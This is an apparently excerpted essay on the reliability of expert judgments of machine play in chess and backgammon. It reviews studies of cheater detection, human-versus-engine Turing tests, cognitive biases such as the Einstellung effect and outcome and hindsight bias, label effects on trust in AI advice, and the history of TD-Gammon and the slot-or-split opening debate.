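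von Hippel, in *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*, describes a private tournament in which eight players met each other twice, making 56 games. Before some games, the researchers told a player that he or she would be a cheater, then sent that player engine suggestions at critical moments. Afterwards everyone could accuse past opponents. A correct accusation earned one point, a false one cost a point, and a cheater lost 1.5 points if the opponent accused them. The players received money according to their final scores.

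*People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*, by PedroPinhata, summarises a podcast on which Smerdon reported the results. The accusations were right 69% of the time. Smerdon compares this with 50% for guessing, but the accuracy of random accusations depends on how many opponents were cheating. If a third were, random accusations would be right a third of the time.

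The 69% figure also covers only the games in which someone chose to accuse. If a player thinks the probability of cheating is p, the expected gain from an accusation is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. The players therefore had a reason not to accuse in doubtful cases, so the figure doesn't measure how many cheaters went unnoticed.

Neither the number of engine moves a cheater played nor the rating gap between the players made an accusation more likely. The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders a player had made in the game, whether or not the opponent had cheated. Smerdon suspects that people blame their opponents to avoid blaming themselves. Blunders may also let the opponent win quickly and smoothly, which looks like strong play.

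The other experiment was an online survey using games from the tournament. Each participant saw seven games and judged whether a particular player had cheated. Participants were given the players' approximate ratings and graphs of the engine's evaluation and the time spent on each move, and they could check the games with their own engines. The researchers balanced games with and without cheating, so guessing would give 50% accuracy in this experiment.

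More than 4,000 people took the survey and verified their ratings. On average, they answered correctly about 54% of the time. Stronger players did better, but years of experience mattered more, and even people who had played for over ten years reached only 58%. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, got three out of seven, but seven games are far too few to judge one person.

Von Hippel reports that 45 people got all seven games right. Luck is enough to explain this, even if no player has a special talent for the task. If 4,000 people each have a 54% chance of being right about each game, we should expect about 54 perfect scores (4,000 × 0.54⁷). A better way to look for talent would be to give those 45 people another set of games.

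Smerdon and von Hippel don't appear to have published a final paper, so we lack the detail needed to check these results properly. The task was also harder than recognising AlphaZero, since the cheaters played most of their moves themselves. But it is a good test of remarks about single moves. If players with engines at hand can barely tell whether someone received a few engine moves, we shouldn't much trust a commentator who says that no human would have played a particular move.

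### Telling a program from a person

In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) tested whether players could tell when their opponent was a program for the whole game. Each of 24 players had eight five-minute games, two against each of four opponents. The opponents were a human club player, the neural network Maia, Stockfish at a reduced level, and Stockfish at full strength. Maia is trained to predict human moves, and the version used imitates players rated about 1100. At the reduced level, Stockfish is set to play an inferior move occasionally. Every opponent replied after about ten seconds, so players could not use speed to identify the programs.

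| Opponent | Judged to be an engine | Judged to be human | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 34 | 71% |
| Maia | 15 | 33 | 31% |
| Stockfish, reduced level | 30 | 18 | 63% |
| Stockfish, full strength | 36 | 12 | 75% |

The players were right in 115 of 192 games, or 60%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always said "engine", though they could not have known this because Eisma and colleagues had told them the proportion of engines might vary. They called the human opponent human 34 times and Maia human 33 times, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart.

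The players were best at recognising an engine when they faced full-strength Stockfish, but this is weak evidence that they recognised its style. Stockfish beat nearly all of them, and they could have inferred that they were facing an engine from how badly they were losing. To test whether players recognise the style itself, the researchers would need a human opponent who wins as easily as Stockfish does, or would have to show players positions and moves without the results.

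The players often gave contradictory reasons. Some said the reduced version of Stockfish must be an engine because it missed obvious checkmates, while others said it must be human for the same reason. Eisma and colleagues conclude that the verdict depends a good deal on what the player expects from humans and computers. A commentator will take a quiet defensive move as confirmation that machines are cold and exact, or a sacrifice as confirmation that they are wild, depending on what they already expect of machines.

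These players' average rating was only 1564 on Lichess's blitz scale, so grandmasters might do better. Within the group, stronger players tended to identify full-strength Stockfish more often (a correlation of 0.37 in absolute value) but also to mistake Maia for a human more often (0.38). With 24 players, both correlations could be due to chance. If they are real, stronger players probably saw correctly that Maia's moves were human-like but didn't know that a program could play that way.

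### Do players know how good their judgment is?

An inaccurate judge can still be useful if they know when they are likely to be wrong. Heck and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, found that 3,388 chess players put their own ability an average of 89 Elo points above their ratings. These players had competed in tournaments for almost 19 years on average, and their precise public ratings, with regular reminders of them, should have helped them learn to judge themselves accurately.

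By the Elo formula, a player 89 points stronger than an opponent would score about 63%, so these players expected to beat people of equal rating by a clear margin. Some may have been improving faster than their ratings showed, but a year later only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve.

The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, while the top-rated players were well calibrated, meaning their estimates matched their results. This is encouraging for researchers who consult grandmasters, but it concerns only players' judgments of their own strength. Smerdon, quoted by PedroPinhata, says that some very strong players greatly overestimate their ability to catch cheats. The difference may come from feedback, since grandmasters find out the result of every game but rarely learn whether a suspicion about an opponent was right. They hardly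 ever get feedback on their claims about what AlphaZero understands.

### Carlsen's ratings of two language models

Commentators sometimes put a number on a machine's strength, which makes their judgments easier to check. In August 2025, Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, held a chess exhibition for general-purpose language models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated Grok's rating at about 800 and o3's at about 1200, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown* and The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI*.

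According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the final ranking would come from a tournament much larger than the exhibition, in which every model played every other. Kaggle ran more than 40 games per pairing. The resulting estimates of the models' Elo on the human scale, listed in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, were well above Carlsen's estimates.

Others have measured o3 differently. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) set it to low reasoning effort and had it play a chess engine at several reduced levels, which they tied to Chess.com ratings. ChessBenchLLM, an online leaderboard, rates language models on Lichess's scale for slow games by having them play programs with fixed ratings. These programs include versions of Maia that have played thousands of games on Lichess.

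| Estimate | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsen, during the final | about 1200 | about 800 |
| Kaggle, reported by Chessdom | 1686 | 1395 |
| ChessBenchLLM, November 2026 | 1334 (95% range 1079–1589) | not listed |
| Kolasani and colleagues, low reasoning effort | 758 | not tested |

Carlsen's estimates were 486 points below Kaggle's figure for o3 and 595 below its figure for Grok. But the measured ratings for o3 differ from each other by more than 900 points, so it is hard to say how wrong he was. Part of that spread comes from the rating scales. ChessBenchLLM estimates that 1816 on its Lichess scale corresponds to about 1560 on the international chess federation's scale. The set-up matters too. Kaggle gave the models only text and did not check their moves for legality, while Kolasani and colleagues let o3 request a list of legal moves but gave it no record of the game so far. They found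 that models' performance varied widely with such details.

Carlsen was better at judging the difference between the two models. He put o3 ahead by 400 points, and Kaggle's figures put it ahead by 291. Those gaps correspond to expected scores of 91% and 84%, so a 4–0 result is consistent with both. But he was watching o3 win every game, so he didn't need expertise to see that it was stronger. He also said that Grok looked as if it had "learnt a few opening moves". Ratings can't be used to test this claim about what the model knows. A test would have to compare Grok's moves in well-known openings with its moves in equally simple positions that are rare in books.

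The figures apply only to those two models. By November 2026, the best language model on ChessBenchLLM had a rating of 2243.

### Could the players have been judging something else?

All these comparisons with engines assume that a player's statement that "White is better" means the same thing as a positive engine score. But players may mean that White has better practical chances, so that a human would rather play White. For example, Black may be able to draw only by finding five difficult moves in a row, while White can play almost anything safely. An engine will score this position as equal because it finds all five moves, but a grandmaster can correctly prefer White because White is easier for a human to play.

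Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tried to calculate this kind of difficulty from an engine's analysis. He takes the line of best moves for both sides and finds the gap Δ, in centipawns, between the best and second-best move at each turn. He then assumes that a player finds the best move with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ is small for players who can tell similar moves apart. He uses 10 for experts and 100 for beginners. If the gap is 20 centipawns at every turn, an expert has an 88% chance of finding each move and a 36% chance of finding eight in a row. For a beginner, the chances are 55% and less than 1%.

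In about 9,500 positions from a world championship in rapid chess, Barthelemy found that the hardest lines for experts were concentrated where the engine's evaluation was nearly equal. This is weak support for the grandmaster's defence because the measure of difficulty is seriously flawed. It rates a choice as hard when the best and second-best moves are close in value, even though an expert who misses the best move then loses very little. If a single brilliant sacrifice saves the game, the gap between the two moves is huge, so the measure rates the sacrifice as easy to find. The measure also combines both sides' moves, so it can't show which side has the harder task.

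Results of human games are better evidence. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, selected 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish scored within a tenth of a pawn of equality and that people often reach on Lichess. For each game from these positions, Park calculated White's actual score minus the score expected given the players' ratings and the time limit. The average of these differences for a position is its skew, δ. A δ of 0.05 means that White scores five percentage points more than expected.

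A skew could be an accident of who happened to play, so Park divided the players' accounts at random into groups A and B and kept only games within a group. He also subtracted the average skew of each opening, leaving the amount by which a position differed from others in the same opening. He then fitted

δ_B = β δ_A + error

to these adjusted skews. If the skews were only noise, β would be about zero. It was 0.69, with a 95% range of 0.65 to 0.74, and measurement error alone could explain why it fell short of 1. When Park repeated the comparison between games from October 2025 and June 2026, β was 0.90. Players' clocks point the same way. In the positions with the largest consistent skews, the side that tended to do worse spent 4.2 seconds on its move and the other side 2.5.

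Two positions that an engine rates as equal can differ reliably for people, and a player could be right to prefer one side. Park does not claim that the position itself causes the difference, because people who choose a certain line may have studied it and know it better than their opponents do. He plans to test this with an experiment that assigns players to positions at random.

The effect is usually too small to account for the errors that Chassy and colleagues found. The typical skew was 0.018, or about two percentage points. That equals about a fifth of a pawn under Lichess's formula for converting centipawns into winning chances, which Eisma and colleagues also used. Only 71 of the 1,661 positions had a skew of at least 0.05 (about half a pawn) in the same direction in both groups, and only four reached 0.10 (a little over a pawn). A player who judges one of these positions clearly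 better for White will therefore usually be wrong about practical chances too.

That conclusion may not hold for other positions. Park studied openings that people had reached at least a thousand times in half a month, and players may avoid lines that turn out badly for them. Practical chances could matter much more in a rare position after a sacrifice, where one side must defend against a long attack. People also discuss these positions most often when they talk about AlphaZero.

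A verdict about practical chances between humans, even if correct, is less useful for studying AlphaZero, whose value estimates concern opponents of its own strength. If a grandmaster says that a sacrifice gives "good chances" because the defence is hard to find, this may predict human games very well but is weak evidence of whether AlphaZero was right to play it. Researchers can avoid the confusion by asking separately about the result with best play, which they can check with an engine, and the likely score between two humans of a stated rating, which they can check with a database of games.

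Researchers could also use Park's positions to test whether strong players judge practical chances well. They could show grandmasters the 71 positions with the most consistent skews, without the engine's score, and ask which side does better in human games. If the grandmasters usually chose correctly, they would be seeing something that the engine's evaluation leaves out. Nobody seems to have tried this.

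## What distorts a commentator's verdict on unfamiliar play?

Asking more commentators does not help if they all share the same bias. Psychologists have measured several biases that could mislead a commentator who sees a strange move and knows that a machine played it and won.

### The first idea that comes to mind

A familiar solution can stop people from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with water-measuring puzzles. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one in which people had to get 100 units using jugs that held 21, 127 and 3. They could fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. After solving five puzzles this way, over 80% of people kept using the same method on puzzles that also had a quicker solution. Then 64% failed a puzzle that only the quicker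 method could solve, compared with 5% of people who had not done the first five.

In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) looked for the same effect in 34 strong chess players. White could force checkmate in two ways in the position they used. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence with a queen sacrifice that young players learn early. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud as they searched. Those who missed the shorter mate then saw a second version, with a black bishop moved to a square where it prevented the smothered mate. A group of weaker players saw only the second version.

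| Players | Average rating | Found the shorter mate when both were possible | Found it when the familiar mate was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| International masters | 2443 | 3 of 6 | all who had missed it |
| Masters | 2305 | 2 of 11 | all who had missed it |
| Candidate masters | 2129 | 0 of 11 | all who had missed it |
| Class A | 1895 | not tested | 5 of 8 |
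| Class B | 1677 | not tested | 1 of 8 |
| Class C | 1506 | not tested | 0 of 8 |

With the familiar mate on the board, the international masters did about as well as class A players did without it, and the masters did about as well as class B players did without it. Bilalić and colleagues estimate the loss at three standard deviations of chess skill, or 600 rating points. By the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent should score about 3%.

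Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who missed one looked for about as long as those who found it (a median of 8 or 9 seconds, against 7 to 10), so carelessness alone doesn't explain their failure.

The effect shrank with skill, but six grandmasters are too few to show that it disappears at that level. All six succeeded, but the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 54%. In a second experiment, with four problems more like those in ordinary games, international masters and grandmasters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%.

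A third experiment tested a long-term plan, which is closer to what commentators on AlphaZero have to judge. Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 specialists in one opening, who knew that a certain pawn advance is right in the standard position but wrong if White's bishop is on e2. They showed the players a position with the bishop on e2 but with a white knight on an unusual square, where its placement made the advance right again. Four of the five grandmasters found the advance, but none of the other seven players did. Most players mentioned it but rejected it, as the grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study often did with AlphaZero's moves in the puzzles.

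Eye movements suggest how the familiar idea keeps players from finding a better one. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe a follow-up with new groups of candidate masters. Again, nobody found the shorter mate when the smothered mate was possible. The players said they were looking for an alternative, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares needed for the smothered mate. Their reports were probably sincere, but anyone relying on them would have been misled about how the players searched.

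In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) found that when a familiar-looking move was good but not the best, 8 of 17 experts and 8 of 17 novices chose it. When the familiar-looking move was a blunder, none of the experts chose it. Experts can apparently drop a familiar idea if they see it fail, so it misleads them most when it is good but not the best.

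Explanations of a machine's moves are often good enough in this sense. A commentator who sees a pawn go to h4 and thinks "attack on the king" will look around the king and find support for the idea. They may never notice that the pawn also keeps a black bishop off g5. A player who overlooks a better move may lose the game, but a commentator who overlooks a better explanation faces no such consequence. That difference is a reason to expect a larger effect on explanations, though this is an extrapolation, because the experiments tested people choosing moves.

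### Knowing who won

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. On average, the students rated the decision to operate 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

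The students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so the result of the operation should not have affected their ratings. Baron and Hershey suggest that a patient's death draws attention to the arguments against operating, which were just as strong beforehand.

The original sample was tiny, but a larger replication found the same effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) tested 692 people and showed each of them only one outcome. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Even the 44 who said outcomes should not count rated successful decisions 0.75 points higher. Professionals seem to make similar mistakes. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study by Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in which basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that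 gave them little information.

Knowing the result can also make it seem more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. People read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four outcomes. Those who were not told the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The effect occurred even when the reported result was false. People told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those told nothing. Across four stories, being told an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

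Being told a result also changed which facts people thought important. One sentence in the story said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, people who did not know the result rated the importance of this fact at 4.28. Those told that the British had won rated it at 5.78, and those told that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

A commentator who knows the result of a chess game has many facts to choose from when explaining it. White's pawn move to h4, for example, looks like the start of the attack if White wins with a rook on the h-file thirty moves later, but like the weakness that exposed White's king if White loses. Commentators who know that AlphaZero won are therefore likely to see too much purpose in its play, connecting its moves into a plan even when some of them had little to do with the victory. Trying to ignore the result may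 not help much, because people in Fischhoff's later experiments overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome.

Hindsight bias has a weaker replication record than outcome bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. Researchers could easily test the effect in chess by showing grandmasters the same moves but telling them different results. If those told that the program won describe more plans than those told that it lost, the extra plans come from knowing the result.

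However, a commentator can reasonably give the result some weight. Baron and Hershey point out that a good outcome can be evidence of a good decision when the decision maker knew something the judge did not. AlphaZero has examined far more continuations than the commentator, so its success is some reason to take a strange move seriously. But one win is weak evidence that a particular move was strong. Suppose the program wins 60% of the time after a strong move and 50% of the time after a mediocre one. If we first think the move is equally likely to be strong or mediocre, a win raises the probability that it was strong from 50% to only 55%.

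### Knowing who played the move

Most people who comment on AlphaZero's games know which moves are AlphaZero's. Experiments on labels suggest that this knowledge can raise or lower their opinion of those moves, depending on what they think of the source.

Radiologists can trust an AI system too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

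| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences overstate the harm if correct suggestions also helped the radiologists. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below its level without AI. Neither study shows how much of the effect came from the advice being labeled as AI, because the participants might have followed a respected colleague just as readily.

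Other experiments keep the content the same and change only the label, and they often find a prejudice against AI. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judging literary style chose AI-written passages 61.5% of the time when a label attributed them to a human, but 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct. Thirteen AI models showed the same bias more strongly, so replacing human judges with language models would not remove it. People in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) trusted reasoning less when they thought it came from an AI than from a human. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the overall quality of the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher with an "Expert" label than with no label.

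Experts may have this prejudice too. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists compared advice from an AI with advice from human experts, without being told which was which. They could not tell the two apart and, overall, preferred the AI's advice. Yet 94% preferred whichever advice they believed came from a human expert. The belief may have raised their opinion of the advice, or they may have liked one answer better and concluded that an expert must have written it. Only an experiment that assigns the "AI" and "expert" labels to the advice could separate these explanations.

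The prejudice is not universal. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 readers on average rated short stories labelled as AI-written no differently from those labelled as human-written. But readers with a better opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the stories labelled as AI-written. A group whose average looks unbiased can therefore contain two opposite biases.

Chess players now know that engines are stronger than they are, so their most likely error is to give a machine's odd moves too much credit, as Kramnik may have done with the stronger checkpoints. Someone who thinks programs play badly will make the opposite error.

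### Holding on to the first answer

An experiment in Lebanon suggests that a stronger source does not always persuade players. *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2024) reports a test of 102 tournament players in the summer of 2023. The players evaluated 20 positions by choosing one of four answers, from a large advantage for White to a large advantage for Black. They then saw another person's answers and could change their own. Each player could win $10 if one randomly chosen answer was right.

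One adviser was an international master rated 2335, who was right 75% of the time. The other was an unrated amateur, who was right 15% of the time, worse than guessing. Both advisers were human, and the players saw only their answers, without supporting moves. The experiment also varied whether players knew which adviser they had or knew only that it could be either.

After seeing the master's answers, the weaker half of the players improved from 31.2% correct to 42.5%, and the stronger half from 41.8% to 50.8%. They could have reached 75% by copying him. When players knew the master disagreed, the weaker half still kept their own answer 47% of the time and the stronger half 53%. The players who had ratings averaged 1490, so the master would be expected to score about 99% against a typical rated player.

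The players did pay attention to the label. When they knew the amateur disagreed with them, they kept their answers about 80% of the time. Bouacida and colleagues found no sign that players could recognise good advice from an unidentified adviser, so the difference probably came mostly from knowing who the adviser was.

These players resisted good advice, while the radiologists accepted much bad advice. The difference may have arisen because the players had written down their own answers first and had not watched the adviser get ten cases right in a row. Differences between medicine and chess could also matter. If answering first does make people resist advice, a commentator who calls a machine's move a mistake on air will be slower to accept an engine's contrary evaluation than one who has not yet spoken. But a commentator who sees the evaluation first may simply find reasons to support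 it.

### Which games people hear about

Even an unbiased commentator can give readers a false impression of how a program plays, because authors choose striking games to write about. When DeepMind announced AlphaZero's 100-game match with Stockfish in 2017, it published ten games, all of them AlphaZero wins. AlphaZero won only 28 of the 100, so ten random games would have included about three wins.

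The choice of which games to write about can also distort a reader's view of a program's style. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program makes a long-term sacrifice in 5% of its games. If an author writes about 60% of those games and 3% of the others, sacrifices will appear in about 51% of the published games. A reader could conclude that the program sacrifices in half its games, when it does so in one in twenty. Annotating the chosen games more carefully would not correct this error.

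Selection can also make an idea look more effective than it is. If authors publish sacrifices that win and leave out those that end in draws, sacrifices will seem to win almost every time. Sadler and Regan's chapter on AlphaZero's sacrifices is good evidence that the program makes them, and it shows how they can work. Finding out how often it makes them and how often they succeed would require counting them in all the games, or in a random sample.

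### When does intuition deserve trust?

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied the successful intuitions of people such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that expert intuition is reliable under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues. They considered chess a good example of a field that meets both conditions. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that an intuition is right, because people can feel sure of intuitions they have had no chance to learn properly.

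Chess is regular even in strange-looking positions, because the rules do not change and both players see the whole board. But to judge a position reliably, an expert also needs to have learned the regularities that apply there. The opening specialists had learned a sound rule about the bishop on e2, and it misled most of them when the knight moved. So an expert whose intuitions are generally reliable in a regular environment can still be wrong in an unfamiliar part of it.

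An expert's surprise at a move is also a sign that the expert's cues may have failed. Suppose that each position has one best move, that a grandmaster's first choice is right in 80% of positions and a program's in 95%, and that their errors are independent. They will choose different moves in at most 24% of positions, and the grandmaster will be right and the program wrong in 4% of all positions. So when they disagree, the grandmaster is right only about one time in six. Real errors are not independent, and many positions have several good moves, but an expert's usual accuracy is still a poor guide to their accuracy about a stronger player's moves that they find strange.

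The practice condition was hard to meet when AlphaZero appeared. Grandmasters had played and studied thousands of games, but mostly games between people, supplemented by older engines. Feedback on the quality of moves is much better now. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) notes that Lichess gives players free access to Stockfish's analysis, which shows how strong each of their moves was and how much advantage it gained or lost. A grandmaster who has spent years checking odd pawn advances this way may have learned to recognise the good ones, so a verdict on a move's quality probably deserves more trust in 2026 than it did in 2017.

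That feedback is useful only if players form an opinion before they look at the engine. It also covers only how good the move is, not why the program played it. Kahneman and Klein's conditions therefore support trusting a grandmaster's opinion of familiar positions and, to some extent, of unfamiliar positions similar to ones the grandmaster has checked. The conditions don't support trusting anyone's intuitions about why the program plays a move, even if that person judges its moves extremely well.

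### Changing one's mind

Grandmasters could reply that a bad first impression does little harm, because they correct it as soon as they see how the game continues. The best-known example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which commentators first suspected was a mistake. Some of the experiments support this. Once the smothered mate was impossible, international masters found the shorter mate in an average of 23 seconds, masters in 44 and candidate masters in 120. In Schut and colleagues' experiment, grandmasters also solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's lines.

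The Lebanese players changed their minds much less readily, but they saw only an adviser's evaluation, not the moves behind it. An expert can check a sequence of moves and can see from it that a feared reply doesn't work. One could test whether this matters by repeating the experiment and giving half the players the adviser's main line as well.

However, a player's first idea can still slow them down after it has stopped working. Bilalić and colleagues gave some players the version without the smothered mate straight away, and those players solved it in 37 seconds on average. Players of similar skill who had already tried the version with both mates took 78 seconds, although they had seen almost the same position before.

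People who do change their minds may also forget how hard the answer was to see. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to 12 experts and asked how many players would find the shorter one. The experts guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find it, but the real figures were 18% and 0%. One expert said that no master would miss it. Similarly, a grandmaster who has seen why a machine's move works could call the idea obvious and underestimate how much the program had found that people had not.

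Seeing how the game continued helps a commentator judge whether the move was good more than it helps them learn why the program played it, because they see only one of the many lines the program searched, usually along with the result.

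## When have experts dismissed machine moves that were good?

Top players of backgammon, chess and Go have rejected moves or verdicts that computers later supported. The later evidence was more conclusive in some games than in others. Backgammon players could use rollouts, chess players had a complete table of one ending, and Go players had only stronger engines.

### Backgammon: slot or split?

Backgammon is a dice race between two players. They move 15 checkers each in opposite directions around a track of 24 places, called points, and then take them off the board. Two or more checkers on a point block the opponent from landing there. A lone checker is called a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. A player who takes off all their checkers before the opponent has taken off any wins a gammon, which counts double.

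Suppose the first roll is 4-1. Most players use the 4 to move a checker from the 13-point to the 9-point, where it can help build a blockade, but they have long disagreed about the 1. Slotting moves a checker from the crowded 6-point to the empty 5-point, the most valuable point to own early in the game. A lone checker can be hit, so the player hopes the opponent misses it and then covers it with a second checker next turn. Splitting instead moves one of the two checkers deep in the opponent's home area one step forward, which gives the pair a better chance of securing a safe point further up. This risks little, because a checker hit there loses little progress.

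The slot is risky. *How to Play the Opening Rolls* (Keith, 2006) lists the rolls that hit each exposed checker. After a slot with 4-1, 19 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit a checker. With 2-1 the other checker lands further back, so only 15 do.

Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, says that players had split with 2-1 for at least 150 years before the 1970s. Then a new generation, many of them strong chess players, took up backgammon in the New York clubs. They slotted with 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 and beat the older players, which seemed to prove them right. By the end of the decade, someone could play a whole tournament without seeing anyone split.

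TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, chose moves that experts disagreed with. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how Tesauro built it at IBM around a neural network that estimates each side's chances of winning a game or a gammon. The network learned from self-play. After each move, training shifted its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board position played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. The stronger versions also used features of the position that he had designed by hand, so their skill did not come entirely from self-play.

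Bill Robertie, a former world champion, wrote about TD-Gammon in the magazine *Inside Backgammon* in 1992 and included a rollout by the program in which the split did better than the slot. A few top players tried the split and had some notable tournament successes, and others followed. By 1995, according to Tesauro, the slot had "virtually disappeared from tournament competition". But Keith's survey of about 2,500 games per roll, played online between 1994 and 2004 mostly by advanced players and experts, found that 36% still slotted with 2-1 and 20% with 4-1.

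### Were the experts right to trust TD-Gammon?

Robertie estimated that the first version of TD-Gammon would lose 0.20 to 0.25 points per game to world-class players. Tesauro notes that this fits the program's loss of 13 points over 51 games against three such players, including Robertie. But 51 games are too few to test the estimate. The standard error would be about 0.19 points per game even without the doubling cube, which lets players raise the stakes and makes results more variable. After beating the third version by one point over 40 games, Robertie thought it was within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans and would be the favourite in a long session because it never tired.

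Kit Woolsey, then rated third in the world, had better grounds for his opinion because he had analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games and used rollouts to check every difficult decision. He concluded that its positional judgment was "far better than mine", though he thought he was still better in some technical positions. He also wrote that the program learned from experience much as people do, but rollouts cannot test that claim about its reasoning.

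The slotters had a good objection to the rollouts. A player whose slot is hit often ends up in a back game, far behind but holding points deep in the opponent's home board and waiting to hit a late blot. Early programs played back games badly, so their rollouts could make the slot look worse than it was.

Tesauro addressed a similar worry. He argued that TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but that it compared positions that were nearly alike, so the errors were similar and mostly cancelled out. This argument is weaker for slotting and splitting, because the two plays tend to lead to different kinds of games.

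In March 1995, the month Tesauro's article appeared, Woolsey warned a newsgroup in *Opening Rolls* (1995) about weak back games and other limits of rollouts. He distinguished between the three rolls rather than rejecting the results altogether, and later programs mostly supported his judgments. The last column below shows the slot's average result minus the split's, in points per game, from *Rollouts of Opening Moves* (2006), which used the program GNU Backgammon.

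| Roll | Woolsey, 1995 | Robertie, 2006 | Slot minus split in the 2006 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | About equal | Slot | +0.0043 |
| 4-1 | Split clearly better | Split, by a substantial margin | −0.0087 |
| 5-1 | Split a bit better | Split probably slightly better | −0.0087 |

Robertie says all three slots rose in value when programs learned to play back games better. The objection had implied this, but only the 2-1 slot overtook the split. He explains that the 4 in a 4-1 puts a checker on the 9-point, where it is so useful that 30 of the next 36 rolls make a good new blocking point, so the player has little need to gamble. The 2 in a 2-1 puts the checker on the 11-point, where it is much less useful. This makes sense, but the 2006 rollouts don't support his view that slotting is a bigger mistake with 4-1 than with 5-1.

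Which play is better also depends on the scoring. In rollouts of a 4-1, the slot won 50.00% of games and the split won 49.84%, but the slot lost more gammons. The slot, which experts used to prefer, is still the right play at a score where gammons don't matter.

These differences are tiny. A gap of 0.0087 points per game is less than one point in a hundred games. I estimate from the gammon rates in the rollouts that a single game's result has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a gap of 0.0087 would reach two standard errors only after about 200,000 games with each play. The tournament victories that made slotting popular in the 1970s, and those that brought back splitting in the 1990s, therefore provided almost no evidence about which opening play was better. Even with 46,656 games, each rollout would have had a standard error of about 0.006 without the program's correction for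 lucky dice, which reduced it to below 0.001.

Some players also copied a correct move from the machines but drew too broad a lesson from it. According to The Gammon Press' *Split or slot in the Opening* (2021), many decided that slotting was nearly always wrong and began to miss strong slots later in the game. In its example, White has rolled 2-1 and faces a strong black home board. Slotting is right by a wide margin, and splitting raises White's chance of losing a gammon from about 20% to 28%.

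### A play that three commentators approved

TD-Gammon's disagreement with experts over a roll of 4-4 was much larger. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, used half the roll to hit a checker and make a point in his home board, and the other half to strengthen his blockade. Three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved. TD-Gammon, built a few years later, would have made the same hit but then advanced the two checkers at the back. Traditional players would have rejected this because it gives up a defensive point they considered better.

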